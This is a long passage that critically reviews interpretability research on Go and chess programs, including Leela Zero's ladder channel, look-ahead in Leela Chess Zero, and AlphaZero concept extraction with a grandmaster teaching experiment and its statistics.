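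Information can travel only two points per block in any direction, so in Du's example the breaker cannot affect the ladder move until the fourth block. Channel 118 differs between the two positions almost as soon as possible. People usually read a ladder by following the zigzag move by move, whereas this looks more like a check for a stone further along the diagonal.

Du also moved one of the attacker's stones so that the ladder disappeared. The network's move probabilities changed completely, but channel 118 looked nearly identical. The channel therefore detects something that matters to ladders, and other parts of the network must determine whether there is a ladder to break. Freiesleben's test requires a component to respond to the concept and to affect the output accordingly, so by that test channel 118 represents at most one ingredient of the human concept.

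Leela Zero's version is also more fragmented than a person's. A Go player treats ladders in all four diagonal directions as the same thing, but the network has a separate mechanism for each. Du studied one direction in detail, and two collaborators found similar channels for the others. The network was also much less accurate on ladders that began shorter or longer than the two lengths Du tested. Du attributes the trouble with long ladders to how seldom players play them out in real games. This fits the suggestion by Tian and colleagues that such networks memorise particular cases.

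How the network forms channel 118 is mostly unexplained. Du traced 154 combinations of block and channel that feed into it, but together they reproduced only 31.5 per cent of the difference between the positions.

Another of Du's experiments used ordinary boards instead of edited activations. Leela Zero's network stores information along the top edge of the board about whether to pass. From the weights of the output layer, Du predicted that good moves on the third row from the bottom would wrongly raise the probability of passing. In an artificial position built to have good moves there, the network gave passing two to three times the probability it gave in rotated copies. Rotating the board does not change the game, and no human concept would explain the difference.

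### The ladder features KataGo receives

Du chose Leela Zero because KataGo receives ladders as input, so a ladder channel in KataGo would not be a rediscovery. Four of the 18 grids in KataGo's main input concern ladders, according to Wu. Three mark the stones that a ladder can capture, in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier. The fourth marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder.

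Wu also trained a version without these and other hand-made features, and without two small rules about passing. After about two days it had a rating of 1168, compared with 1329 for the standard version. At those ratings, the standard version would be expected to score about 72 per cent against it. The features speed up learning, but the network improves without them. Wu compared only playing strength. Applying Du's method to the version without the features would be a fair test of whether a second self-play program develops a similar indicator for ladder breakers.

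### Calculation or recognition of longer patterns

The chess experiments are strong evidence that the network's move can depend on information about a later move. That resembles human calculation, but a large store of learned patterns could produce the same results. For example, the network might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the king is on h8, a rook can reach the h-file and nothing can block it. Such a network would also need to record whether the rook can reach h4, so patching h4 would ruin its answer too.

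The two explanations differ for unfamiliar positions, where a player who calculates can find a combination of moves they have never seen, while one who relies on patterns needs to have met something similar. The heads for piece movement suggest calculation, because the network uses them in a wide range of positions. The specialised heads for checkmates and the network's failures in Cruz's composed positions suggest patterns. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot determine which explanation is right, and both may be partly right, with general knowledge of how pieces move supporting many learned patterns.

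A more direct test would use the network's two outputs, its choice of move and its prediction of the result. Researchers could remove every example of one tactic from the positions used to train the prediction, but keep them in those used to train move choice. A network that calculates could still follow the moves and recognise that they win, whereas one that relies on patterns would have no basis for predicting the result.

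### Selected puzzles and mixed activations

Jenner and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof, so it is reasonable to choose positions where look-ahead is most likely. But their filters also affected the results. In 83 per cent of their puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the square where the player has just moved, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In the other 17 per cent of their puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker, and the link in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of that head's weights.

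The selection of tactical puzzles leaves out quiet positions, where there is often no forced line to find and players rely on long-term judgements. People and programs seem most likely to differ in those judgements, so results from the puzzles are only weak evidence against the expectation that self-play systems learn concepts alien to humans.

Patching also creates a state that no real position would produce, because one square's activations come from a position where the mate fails and the rest come from a position where it works. Setting an attention weight to zero is artificial too, since a square's attention weights normally add up to one. The controls partly address this problem. Blocking a random square or the heads for the wrong piece did little damage, so general disruption cannot explain the results for the piece-movement heads.

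The control for patching squares is weaker because an unrelated square has nearly the same activations in both versions of a position, so copying them across hardly disturbs the network. The push at layer 13 moves the activations furthest, so its results need the most caution.

### Look-ahead as a demand of the task

Chess players constantly look ahead and talk about it, but the network may look ahead simply because its task requires it. It learned to predict the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela Chess Zero, so it had to anticipate some of what those searches find, whether or not it resembled a human player in other ways.

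The network and human players may both look ahead because they share a task. This is hardly an objection to the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a shared task is one reason to expect shared concepts. But shared look-ahead is weak evidence that people can follow the network's thinking. Stockfish also looks ahead, and people don't take that as a sign that it thinks like a grandmaster.

What the network represents about the moves it anticipates matters more. In the mating example, the ideas are ordinary, such as the squares a rook attacks and a piece that blocks its line. The puzzles end in a mate or a clear gain that any experienced player can recognise, so the experiments did not test whether the network also evaluates those future positions using ideas that no player has.

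## Extracting concepts that human games lack

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that no player has. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that separates them. This method needs no list of human concepts. It also covers the late layers of the network, where McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the factors they found.

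### Positions where two strong versions disagree

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier and longer version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) describe how they collected the positions. They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from a range of standard openings, because the trained program would otherwise repeat the same game. They then compared the final network with a checkpoint from 512,000 training steps, which is 75 Elo points weaker. By the usual formula, the final version should score about 61 per cent against it. The researchers kept 3,974 positions in which the two versions preferred different moves, about three per game.

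The weaker version was already very strong, so a move that only the final version prefers may depend on something the network learned late. But two strong versions can also choose different moves that are equally good, as AlphaZero's separate training runs did in the Ruy Lopez. The 3,974 positions probably include both kinds of difference.

### From two lines of play to one vector

For each position, the search supplies rejected lines and a chosen line that is five or ten moves long, counting each side's turn as a move. A rejected line has to be clearly worse than the chosen one, with an evaluation at least 0.2 lower or noticeably fewer simulations. Otherwise, the search may have picked between the two almost at random.

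The network's activations at step *t* are **z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> on the chosen line and **z**<sub>*t,j*</sub><sup>−</sup> on a rejected line that branches off at step *j*. Schut and colleagues look for the concept vector **v** that solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

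Here *T* is the length of the line and *T̃* is the latest step at which a rejected line may branch off, usually *T* − 5. The constraints require the chosen line to score at least as high as every rejected line at every step. Minimising the total size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, as in McGrath and colleagues' probes.

As published, the problem has a trivial solution, a vector of zeros, which gives every line the same score, satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible size. The researchers' program presumably ruled this out, for example by requiring the chosen line to score higher by some margin. The example below uses a margin of 1 and a network with only two activations.

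| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |

The vector (0.6, 0.2) works because the chosen line scores 1.0 higher than the rejected line at the first step and 1.6 higher at the second. Its weights add up to 0.8. The vector (0.5, 0) also works, with a margin of exactly 1.0 at both steps, and its weights add up to only 0.5. The method therefore picks (0.5, 0) and gives no weight to the second activation, which was higher on the rejected line at the first step.

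The same procedure works for plans that prevent something. If the chosen line keeps a danger low, the inequality is reversed, and the solution is the same vector with its sign flipped. The interpretation changes from "more of this is good" to "less of this is good".

### Why separating two lines is easy

The layer just before the network splits into its two outputs (layer 19 in the researchers' numbering) has 16,384 activations. By the published formula, one position supplies at most a few dozen constraints. With one weight per activation, there are so many more weights than constraints that some vector will nearly always separate the lines, and that vector may reflect a detail unrelated to why one line is better.

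In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) gave language models four chess positions that followed Stockfish's best move and four that followed a weaker one, and asked for a general rule that was true only of the good positions. Claude Fable 5 proposed that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, which fitted all eight examples. The rule failed on eight "nearby negatives", which follow the good line for several moves and then replace one move with a mistake. The queens were still on d1 and a5 in all eight, although the advantage was gone.

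The AlphaZero method has a similar safeguard. Rejected lines that branch off later share their first moves with the chosen line, so a detail present before the branch cannot distinguish the two. The safeguard is weaker for five-move lines, in which *T̃* is zero.

A vector could also fail by being too general. Every chosen line leads to a position that the search rates more highly, so a vector that only encoded how favorable a position is would satisfy most of the constraints in most positions. Evidence from Leela Chess Zero suggests that such a vector isn't easy to find. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart trained a linear probe to tell preferred lines from rejected ones across many positions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.58, when guessing would give about 0.5. Some of the features in that study worked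 as lookup tables for a single line of play. However, Poupart sampled the rejected lines without requiring them to be much worse than the preferred ones, which made the two groups harder to tell apart.

### Tests on labelled concepts

Schut and colleagues first checked that their method could recover concepts people already have. They fitted vectors on part of a labelled collection and counted how many constraints held on the rest, where a random direction would satisfy about half.

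| Labelled concepts | Layer 19 | Policy layer |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a type of piece | 99% | 99% |
| Stockfish 8's evaluation terms | 76% | 77% |
| Strategic themes, such as knight outposts | 92% | 90% |
| Openings | 100% | 100% |

The policy layer is an early part of the branch that computes move probabilities. The average for Stockfish's terms is low partly because of the terms themselves. Vectors for one player's mobility satisfied nearly every constraint, while those for the difference in mobility between the players satisfied 70 to 80 per cent in layer 19. All six endgame scores for queens and space had identical results, with 30 per cent of constraints satisfied in layer 19. Stockfish probably gives these terms no endgame value, which would leave no concept to extract.

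The strategic themes are the most relevant test. Only they and the openings used chosen and rejected lines from the search, and openings are easy to recognise. There were 14 themes with 100 positions each. The test shows that a vector for a theme works on new positions with the same theme, but a vector that only represented "going well" might also pass. Testing each vector on the other 13 themes would show whether it had captured anything specific to its own theme.

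The method needs little data. About 10 examples gave nearly the same accuracy as the full set for types of piece, and 10 to 25 were enough for strategic themes. But a vector from AlphaZero's own games starts from the lines in a single position, so these results don't show that such a vector will work in other positions.

### Amplifying a concept

To test whether a concept vector influences the network's move, Schut and colleagues shifted the activations **z** towards it and let the network finish its computation:

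$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z} + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}\,\mathbf{v}$$

Concept amplification replaces a fraction α of the network's original activations with a concept vector scaled by β. The researchers tested it on the strategic puzzles, each of which has a set of correct moves, and counted how often the network's preferred move was in that set. Amplifying a puzzle's own theme could raise the share of correct moves. Vectors that had satisfied more of their test constraints produced larger gains, which is good evidence that these vectors capture something the network uses.

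The researchers settled on a β of 0.01, so with α at 0.5 the formula halves the original activations and adds a vector only 1 per cent as long as what remains. Most of the change is therefore shrinkage, which alone could alter the preferred move. Comparing good and poor vectors partly controls for this, since the shrinkage is the same for both, but a random vector of the same length would be a cleaner control. On the two themes used for tuning, raising β from 0.01 to 2 lowered the policy-layer score from 59.4 to 40.3.

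Amplification tested only themes that people had already labelled. A new concept has no set of correct moves to compare with, so the researchers needed other ways to decide which candidates to keep.

### The teachability filter

Many candidate vectors describe a familiar idea or fit only the position they came from. Schut and colleagues want concepts that help with new positions, so they test whether a weaker network can learn each candidate from examples:

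1. Run the search on 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games. Keep as prototypes those in which the vector scores the chosen line at least as high as a rejected line at every step.
2. As the student, take the latest checkpoint that prefers the same move as AlphaZero in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes.
3. Train the student on some of the prototypes, bringing its move probabilities closer to AlphaZero's.
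4. On the remaining prototypes, count how often the student now prefers AlphaZero's move.

The teaching test matters because a set of prototypes may have nothing in common. At any one step, a random vector has about an even chance of scoring the chosen line higher. If the five steps were independent, a random vector would score the chosen line higher at every step in about one position out of 32, or more than 900 of the 30,000. Successive positions in a line are similar, so the real number would be higher. The researchers used random vectors to select positions for a control group of students.

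Students that trained on a concept's prototypes learned faster than the control group. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they matched AlphaZero's moves on new ones as often as a checkpoint with 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of self-play. Since the test positions were new, the students had not simply memorised the answers.

But these students also improved more than the control group on randomly chosen positions, so the prototypes may have been better lessons in chess generally, as well as in one concept. In the published examples, the student is AlphaZero after 16,000 training steps. Kramnik had seen it lose pieces in bad exchanges at that stage, so it still had a lot of ordinary chess to learn.

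The filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the rule for choosing a student. Many candidates may have failed because no suitable checkpoint disagreed with AlphaZero often enough, so the figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. Passing the filter doesn't guarantee that people can learn a concept either, because the student shares AlphaZero's architecture and early training and can learn a pattern in a form that would mean nothing to a person.

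### Comparing the range of human and AlphaZero games

The researchers looked for knowledge that people lack by comparing grandmasters' games with AlphaZero's. They took 17,184 positions from each, ran them through AlphaZero's network, and calculated the rank of each set of activations. Rank is the number of independent directions the activations cover. If two activations always rise and fall together in a set of positions, they contribute one direction, but a single position where they don't raises that to two.

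| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Policy layer | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games cover 412 more directions than human games do in layer 19 and 227 more in the policy layer, increases of 5.2 and 3.5 per cent. Two layers in the branch that predicts the result showed almost no difference. Greater variety on the board doesn't explain the extra directions. AlphaZero plays longer games than people do, which might have produced more varied positions, but the human positions were slightly more varied in the raw input. Schut and colleagues take the extra directions as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack, and they searched for concepts in layer 19 and the policy layer.

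### The novelty filter

The second filter applies the same comparison to each concept vector. For each set of games, the researchers find the directions that best summarise the activations, **u**<sub>1</sub>, **u**<sub>2</sub> and so on. They then check how closely the first *k* of them can reproduce the vector:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\rVert^2$$

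Suppose the vector is (3, 4), the first human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's first direction is (0, 1). The human direction reproduces the 3 but not the 4, which leaves a squared error of 16. AlphaZero's direction leaves a squared error of 9, so the novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7. A concept passes only if its score is positive for every *k* the researchers tried.

The novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both, so nearly all rejections happen at the teachability filter.

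AlphaZero's directions also have an advantage because the concept vectors come from AlphaZero's games. One could test the filter by extracting vectors for familiar concepts, such as recapturing a piece, from AlphaZero's games in the same way and counting how many it classifies as novel. If most were classified as novel, the filter would be detecting a vector's source rather than whether people know the concept.

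### Whether "absent from human games" means "new to humans"

Both sets of positions pass through AlphaZero's network, so the comparison measures which positions people reach rather than what they understand about them. When a grandmaster overlooks a strong plan, the activations for that position still contain whatever AlphaZero's network computes about the plan. The comparison would count the plan's directions as part of human games, even though the player missed it. The novelty filter could therefore reject an idea that is new to people, because the idea applies in ordinary positions.

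A concept that humans already understand can also be mistaken for a new one. Players may understand a type of position well but avoid it because it is hard to handle with little time on the clock. If AlphaZero reaches such positions more often, its games will cover directions that human games don't.

The difference in rank is also less impressive than it looks. Each position can add at most one direction, so as few as 412 unusual positions, 2.4 per cent of AlphaZero's sample, could account for the whole gap in layer 19. A direction that appears once counts as much towards rank as one that appears in every game. The network also trained entirely on self-play, so its activations may vary more on positions like those it trained on, regardless of which concepts they contain.

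The totals also do not establish that AlphaZero's games cover everything human games do. They could be the same even if the human positions covered hundreds of directions that AlphaZero's lack. Calculating the rank of the two sets combined would show whether there are such directions. Comparing two sets of human games, such as amateur and grandmaster games, would show whether a gap of 5 per cent is unusual.

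Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is partly subjective, because a complex new idea may be closely related to general ones that players know, such as sacrificing material or creating a long-term weakness. They argue that such an idea can still be new if it applies to particular arrangements of pieces in an unfamiliar way. They also note that their method produces no written description of a concept, and that any description in ordinary language would sound like existing concepts because words already have meanings.

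*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) goes further, arguing that people and machines form different concepts and need new words to communicate about them. This is reasonable, but it makes claims of novelty hard to refute, because a familiar-sounding description would never count against a concept's novelty. The evidence would then have to come from what players can do after learning the concept.

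### One concept and its prototypes

Schut and colleagues illustrate one of the surviving concepts with several prototypes. In one, the natural square for White's undeveloped bishop is e3, but AlphaZero first plays it to g5. If Black attacks the bishop by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, it retreats to e3, and the position differs from the one after playing directly to e3 only in that Black's pawn is on h6.

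The pawn matters in a variation where White gives up the queen for only a knight and a bishop, then continues developing pieces. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White is better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

In another prototype, White's king stands on b1, and AlphaZero moves the queen to d2. The move stops a black knight from settling on e4 and protects a pawn on f4. It also prepares to advance the b-pawn in front of White's own king, an advance most players would avoid. In a third, a bishop move ties a black rook to defending a pawn before White starts play on the other side of the board. In a fourth, Black improves a bishop while preventing White from advancing a pawn.

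All four examples begin with a quiet move that limits the opponent or provokes a weakness, usually before a more active plan. Schut and colleagues describe the concept similarly, as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes. They concede that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common for AlphaZero.

The queen sacrifice may not be part of the concept. In the search's main line for that position, the players exchange knights first and the sacrifice never arises. The constraints use that line, so the vector may reflect only the provocation of the pawn. A person who studies a prototype naturally remembers its most spectacular variation, but that variation may not be what made the position a prototype.

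### A graph of related concepts

Schut and colleagues built a graph to describe new concepts in terms of known ones. They measured how strongly each concept was present in 2,000 positions, then used regression to predict that strength from the strengths of all the others. They drew an arrow between two concepts when one made a statistically significant contribution to predicting the other. They used human games for concepts that belong to a single position and AlphaZero's games for concepts that span a sequence of moves.

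The concept above was most strongly linked to space and recapturing. It predicted more space for White, but more existing space predicted less of the concept. The researchers reason that a plan to gain space makes most sense when there is little of it. The concept and recapturing each predicted more of the other, perhaps because several of the plans involve winning back material later.

These links are suggestive, but the graph has 180,609 of them among 791 concepts. That is 29 per cent of the possible number, so each concept links to about 228 others on average. Chance alone would produce about 40 per concept at the 5 per cent significance level. With so many links, a reader can usually find a few that fit an interpretation, although choosing only the largest makes this harder.

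The researchers had also removed 580 of the original 1,371 concepts because they were almost perfectly correlated with others. Some of this duplication is harmless, such as the middle-game and combined versions of one Stockfish term, but it still makes the number of vectors a method produces a poor guide to the number of separate ideas.

To check the graph, the researchers trained students on one concept and tested them on others. The students improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, after allowing for how easy each concept was to learn. The links therefore seem to reflect some shared knowledge.

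### A new concept, a new weighting or more calculation

Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, so their main claim doesn't depend on whether AlphaZero's concepts are themselves new. That question does matter for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a program that uses the same concepts as people but weighs them differently would support it. A program that relies on concepts people lack would suggest that learners of the same game can develop different concepts.

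Most of what the researchers report looks like a new weighting of standard ideas, such as provoking a weakness, preventing the opponent's plan and gaining space. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant in a given position. It puts less emphasis on material and more on space and active pieces, and it switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. In another prototype, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero moves the queen towards the opposite side, which is the only way to keep an advantage.

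Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" only for machine concepts that cannot effectively be translated into human ones. They distinguish these from concepts that people don't yet have but could understand with effort or a good explanation. If the descriptions above are roughly right, AlphaZero's concept isn't alien in this sense. The teachability filter would tend to remove alien concepts anyway.

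A combination of known ideas can still count as a concept if it helps a player more than its separate parts do. A fork is only two attacks at once, but players find it useful enough to name and teach. The same might be true of a particular kind of quiet move before a pawn advance. Researchers could subtract from a new concept vector everything that vectors for human concepts can reproduce, use what remains to select prototypes, and repeat the teaching test. If students still learned something useful from those prototypes, the concept would be more than a new mixture of known ones. Testing the vectors in Chess960 would also help, since *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* notes that Schut and colleagues examined only standard chess.

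The motifs that Press and Golubev collected give some idea of how much of an engine's play known concepts can explain. Eight language models wrote 192 rules as short computer programs, built from ideas such as material, passed pawns and king safety. The researchers scored each rule from 0 to 1 on new positions, using its worst result across good positions, bad ones and nearby negatives. The best model's rules averaged 0.30. Picking the best of the selected rules for each position raised the average to 0.66, but this inflates the score because it used the test answers. Combinations of familiar ideas can therefore account for a fair number of an engine's choices, but the engine was Stockfish, and no one had selected the positions for being hard to explain.

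Strong players may instead have the concept but lack the calculation. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess website Lichess, argues this using the bishop move to g5. Players know about provoking a weakness and may well consider it here. But to see why it matters, they have to notice a queen sacrifice several moves later and judge correctly that one pawn decides whether it works. The article adds that weighing ideas against each other is often harder than finding them.

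How the researchers chose positions counts somewhat against this explanation. They compared the two versions' move preferences without search, so the final network had at least learned to favour a different move without calculating every variation. It might have learned this from a concept or from many similar positions. If calculation is what holds grandmasters back, a few worked examples should help them little in new positions, whereas examples could teach them a missing concept.

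## Teaching machine concepts to human players

Schut and colleagues tried to teach the concepts they had extracted to four elite chess players. The 2023 version of the study lists the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Gukesh became world champion in 2024, and Hou is a former women's world champion.

### An hour of lessons from AlphaZero

The experiment worked like an ordinary chess lesson with puzzles. Each puzzle was a prototype of one concept, and its solution was the move AlphaZero chose. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, which differed from player to player.

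1. In two hours, the grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, writing down a move and the thinking behind it.
2. In one hour, the grandmaster studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main line and some alternatives.
3. In another two hours, the grandmaster tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The puzzles were split at random between a test before the lesson and a test after it. The players worked at home. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which concept a puzzle belonged to, so they had to work out what the examples had in common. Three of them had 12 puzzles in each phase, which gave them about ten minutes per puzzle in the tests and five in the lesson.

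Schut and colleagues published the scores without saying whose they were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| *All four* | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The journal article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be correct for 7 out of 16, so one of the two figures is probably an error. After the lesson, the players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

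Before the lesson, the grandmasters found a quarter of AlphaZero's moves, about what they would get by picking at random from four sensible moves in each position. In one puzzle, a grandmaster took a long time but found AlphaZero's knight move unaided and called it "by far the best move". Evidently, an idea could pass the novelty filter and still be found by a grandmaster without teaching.

### How much of the gain could be luck

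A simple check is a sign test, which uses only the direction of each change. Ten concepts changed. If better and worse were equally likely, the probability of a split at least as uneven as eight to two, in either direction, would be

$$2 \times \frac{45 + 10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 0.11$$

That isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level. But the sign test doesn't account for the size of the changes, so it can miss a real effect in a small sample.

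Schut and colleagues report a much firmer result. They give an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average is right, since 11 more solved puzzles across 13 concepts is 0.85. The standard error doesn't fit the published counts. The ordinary formula for *n* concepts with changes *d<sub>i</sub>* is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

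Each change is a whole number of puzzles. Eight changes are positive, three are zero and two are negative, and they add up to 11. The set with the least spread that meets these conditions has five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1. Its squared deviations add up to 15.7, so the smallest possible standard error is √(15.7/156), or 0.32.

Schut and colleagues may have used another method, but the size of the standard error affects whether chance could explain the average gain. With a standard error of 0.12, the gain would be seven standard errors above zero, and chance could be ruled out. With a standard error of 0.32, it is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.02 or higher. If the changes were less even but had the same total, the *p*-value could exceed 0.05. The figure is hard to check because the 2023 version gives the change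 in score for only two individual concepts, and the researchers withhold the players' answers for privacy.

Comparing 13 of 52 puzzles solved with 24 of 51 as if every puzzle were independent also gives a *p*-value of about 0.02 and a plausible range for the gain of roughly 4 to 40 percentage points. Puzzles that share a player and a concept are not independent, so the true range is probably wider. One player accounts for 5 of the 11 additional solutions. Without that player, the scores rise from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, which would happen fairly often by chance (*p* is about 0.14).

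The grandmasters probably improved, but the experiment was too small to measure by how much. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and call the study a proof of concept.

### AlphaZero's move as the only right answer

A player solved a puzzle by choosing AlphaZero's move, though other moves were sometimes good too. Schut and colleagues removed positions where AlphaZero's evaluation disagreed with the results of further self-play, where that evaluation changed abruptly along the line, or where endgame tables already gave the solution. They didn't require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives. They explain that the program's evaluations are noisy, and that such a rule would have left mostly tactical puzzles and removed interesting strategic ones.

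One drawback was that some puzzles had several reasonable answers. In one drawn position, AlphaZero offers an exchange of pawns that forces the draw. A grandmaster objected that Black could keep playing without risk and hope for a mistake, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero evaluates moves as if its opponent were equally strong, so its evaluation gives no basis for choosing one drawing move over another. In another drawn position, AlphaZero moves a rook to d1, while the grandmaster wanted to move it to e1 or bring the king there. The researchers concede that this puzzle teaches little because many other moves are just as good.

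When several moves are equally good, a player can raise their score by learning which ones AlphaZero tends to choose, without playing any better. Scoring the same answers with a separate strong engine would help distinguish this from real improvement. If the grandmasters' moves lost less value by that engine's evaluation after the lesson, they had learned something about chess.

Other scoring rules may have hidden some learning. A correct move counted as wrong if the player's notes gave incorrect reasoning. After the lesson, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which also counted as wrong. The researchers suggest that players may have learned a concept but fallen back on old habits. Comparing how often the players considered AlphaZero's move before and after the lesson would test this and use more of the data than looking only at their final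 choices.

### Practice and priming

The experiment with grandmasters had no control group, so part of their gain could come from practice with this kind of puzzle. When the researchers taught concepts to weaker versions of AlphaZero, they did include a comparison with versions trained on other positions.

The lesson could also have primed the grandmasters to look for odd moves. Every puzzle came from a position where two very strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the obvious move was often wrong. After an hour of seeing quiet manoeuvres and long-term sacrifices beat their own choices, they may have learned to distrust their first idea, which would help with any concept, including ones they had never studied.

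Schut and colleagues acknowledge that priming may explain part of the improvement. They reply that top players already search routinely for non-obvious ideas, so they should be harder to prime than weaker players. This is reasonable, but the players' notes suggest that priming was still possible. In one puzzle, a grandmaster sacrificed a bishop to attack the king, which leads only to a draw, while AlphaZero kept an advantage with a modest pawn move. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the decision to sacrifice "too emotional". A player who has just made that mistake may well be more cautious in the next puzzle, whatever its concept.

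The grandmasters could have served as their own controls. Each could have taken the first test on four concepts, studied only two, and taken the second test on all four. Priming and practice would raise the scores for all four concepts, while learning would further raise the scores for the two they had studied. But this design would need far more puzzles. If half of the 22-point gain came from priming and practice, a controlled study would need over 300 test puzzles in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the other half. Four grandmasters with a few hours each could not solve that many, so a larger study would probably need weaker players, who might need more explanation than a set of examples.

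Prior knowledge is a further complication, because a player who already knew AlphaZero's style well would have had less to gain from the lesson. Kramnik had studied its games closely as a co-author of the earlier work on its chess knowledge, and some of the games had been public since 2017.

### One concept learned and one not

The clearest success was with the concept of restraining the opponent or provoking a weakness before taking action. One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one puzzle, before the lesson, the player developed the bishop directly to e3, whereas AlphaZero first plays it to g5 to provoke a pawn move. In another, the player pushed a pawn to g5, but AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move.

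Schut and colleagues describe the two puzzles the player solved after the lesson. In one, White moves a bishop to b3 to attack a pawn, forcing a black rook to defend it passively, and then starts play on the other side of the board. In the other, Black moves a bishop to c6, which improves the piece and makes advancing the f-pawn a bad idea for White. These positions look quite different from those in the lesson, so the player could not have solved them by repeating a move.

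Still, a single success of this size is weak evidence. A player with a constant 25 per cent chance of solving each puzzle would go from none of four to at least two of four about 8 per cent of the time. With 13 concepts, luck alone should produce about one such case.

The clearest failure involved a concept in which White is a pawn down but has more space and leaves Black's pieces with little to do. Before the lesson, one grandmaster correctly advanced a pawn to g4 in such a position. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the player described the idea well, saying that White was in no hurry and Black had no counterplay. In a later puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero advances its a-pawn to weaken Black's pawns. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black can answer with a rook move that tries to hold on to the extra material. AlphaZero advances the pawn anyway because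 it evaluates the rook as badly placed there.

Schut and colleagues conclude that the player did not learn the concept, which may be inherently difficult or need more examples. But the player had solved a puzzle based on it before the lesson and could explain it afterwards. The player seems to have failed to judge that space was worth more than material in this position. That fits the researchers' view that AlphaZero and people differ mainly in how they weigh concepts. It also suggests that a player can explain an idea and still misapply it, so grandmasters' comments cannot replace the test scores.

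The grandmasters described some of AlphaZero's moves as "something new" and "not natural", but the one who regretted the sacrifice said AlphaZero's pawn move was "within [the] human perspective".

Some of AlphaZero's moves may be of little use to human players, even those who understand the idea. In one puzzle, it moves its queen to a1 and lets Black start an attack on its king, because it has calculated a knight move that refutes the attack. The grandmaster admired the refutation but would have worried about keeping the queens on the board. A player who copied the queen move in similar positions, without calculating as deeply, would sometimes lose to the attack.

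### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Professional players have had years to learn from strong programs, so their games offer evidence on a much larger scale. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, review several studies of Go. In one, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off at a gain of two points in under two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

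A rise after 2017 could have had other causes, so Shin and colleagues compared players with and without access to the new programs. Korean players doing military service could not use the programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is much better evidence than the rise alone that the programs caused the improvement. But military service may also have left less time for study, and the comparison doesn't show what the players with access learned.

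In a separate study, Shin and colleagues found that players' decisions improved as they played more novel moves. They take this as a sign that the programs encouraged people to explore new strategies. But a player may have either devised a move that is new to the historical record or memorised it from a program.

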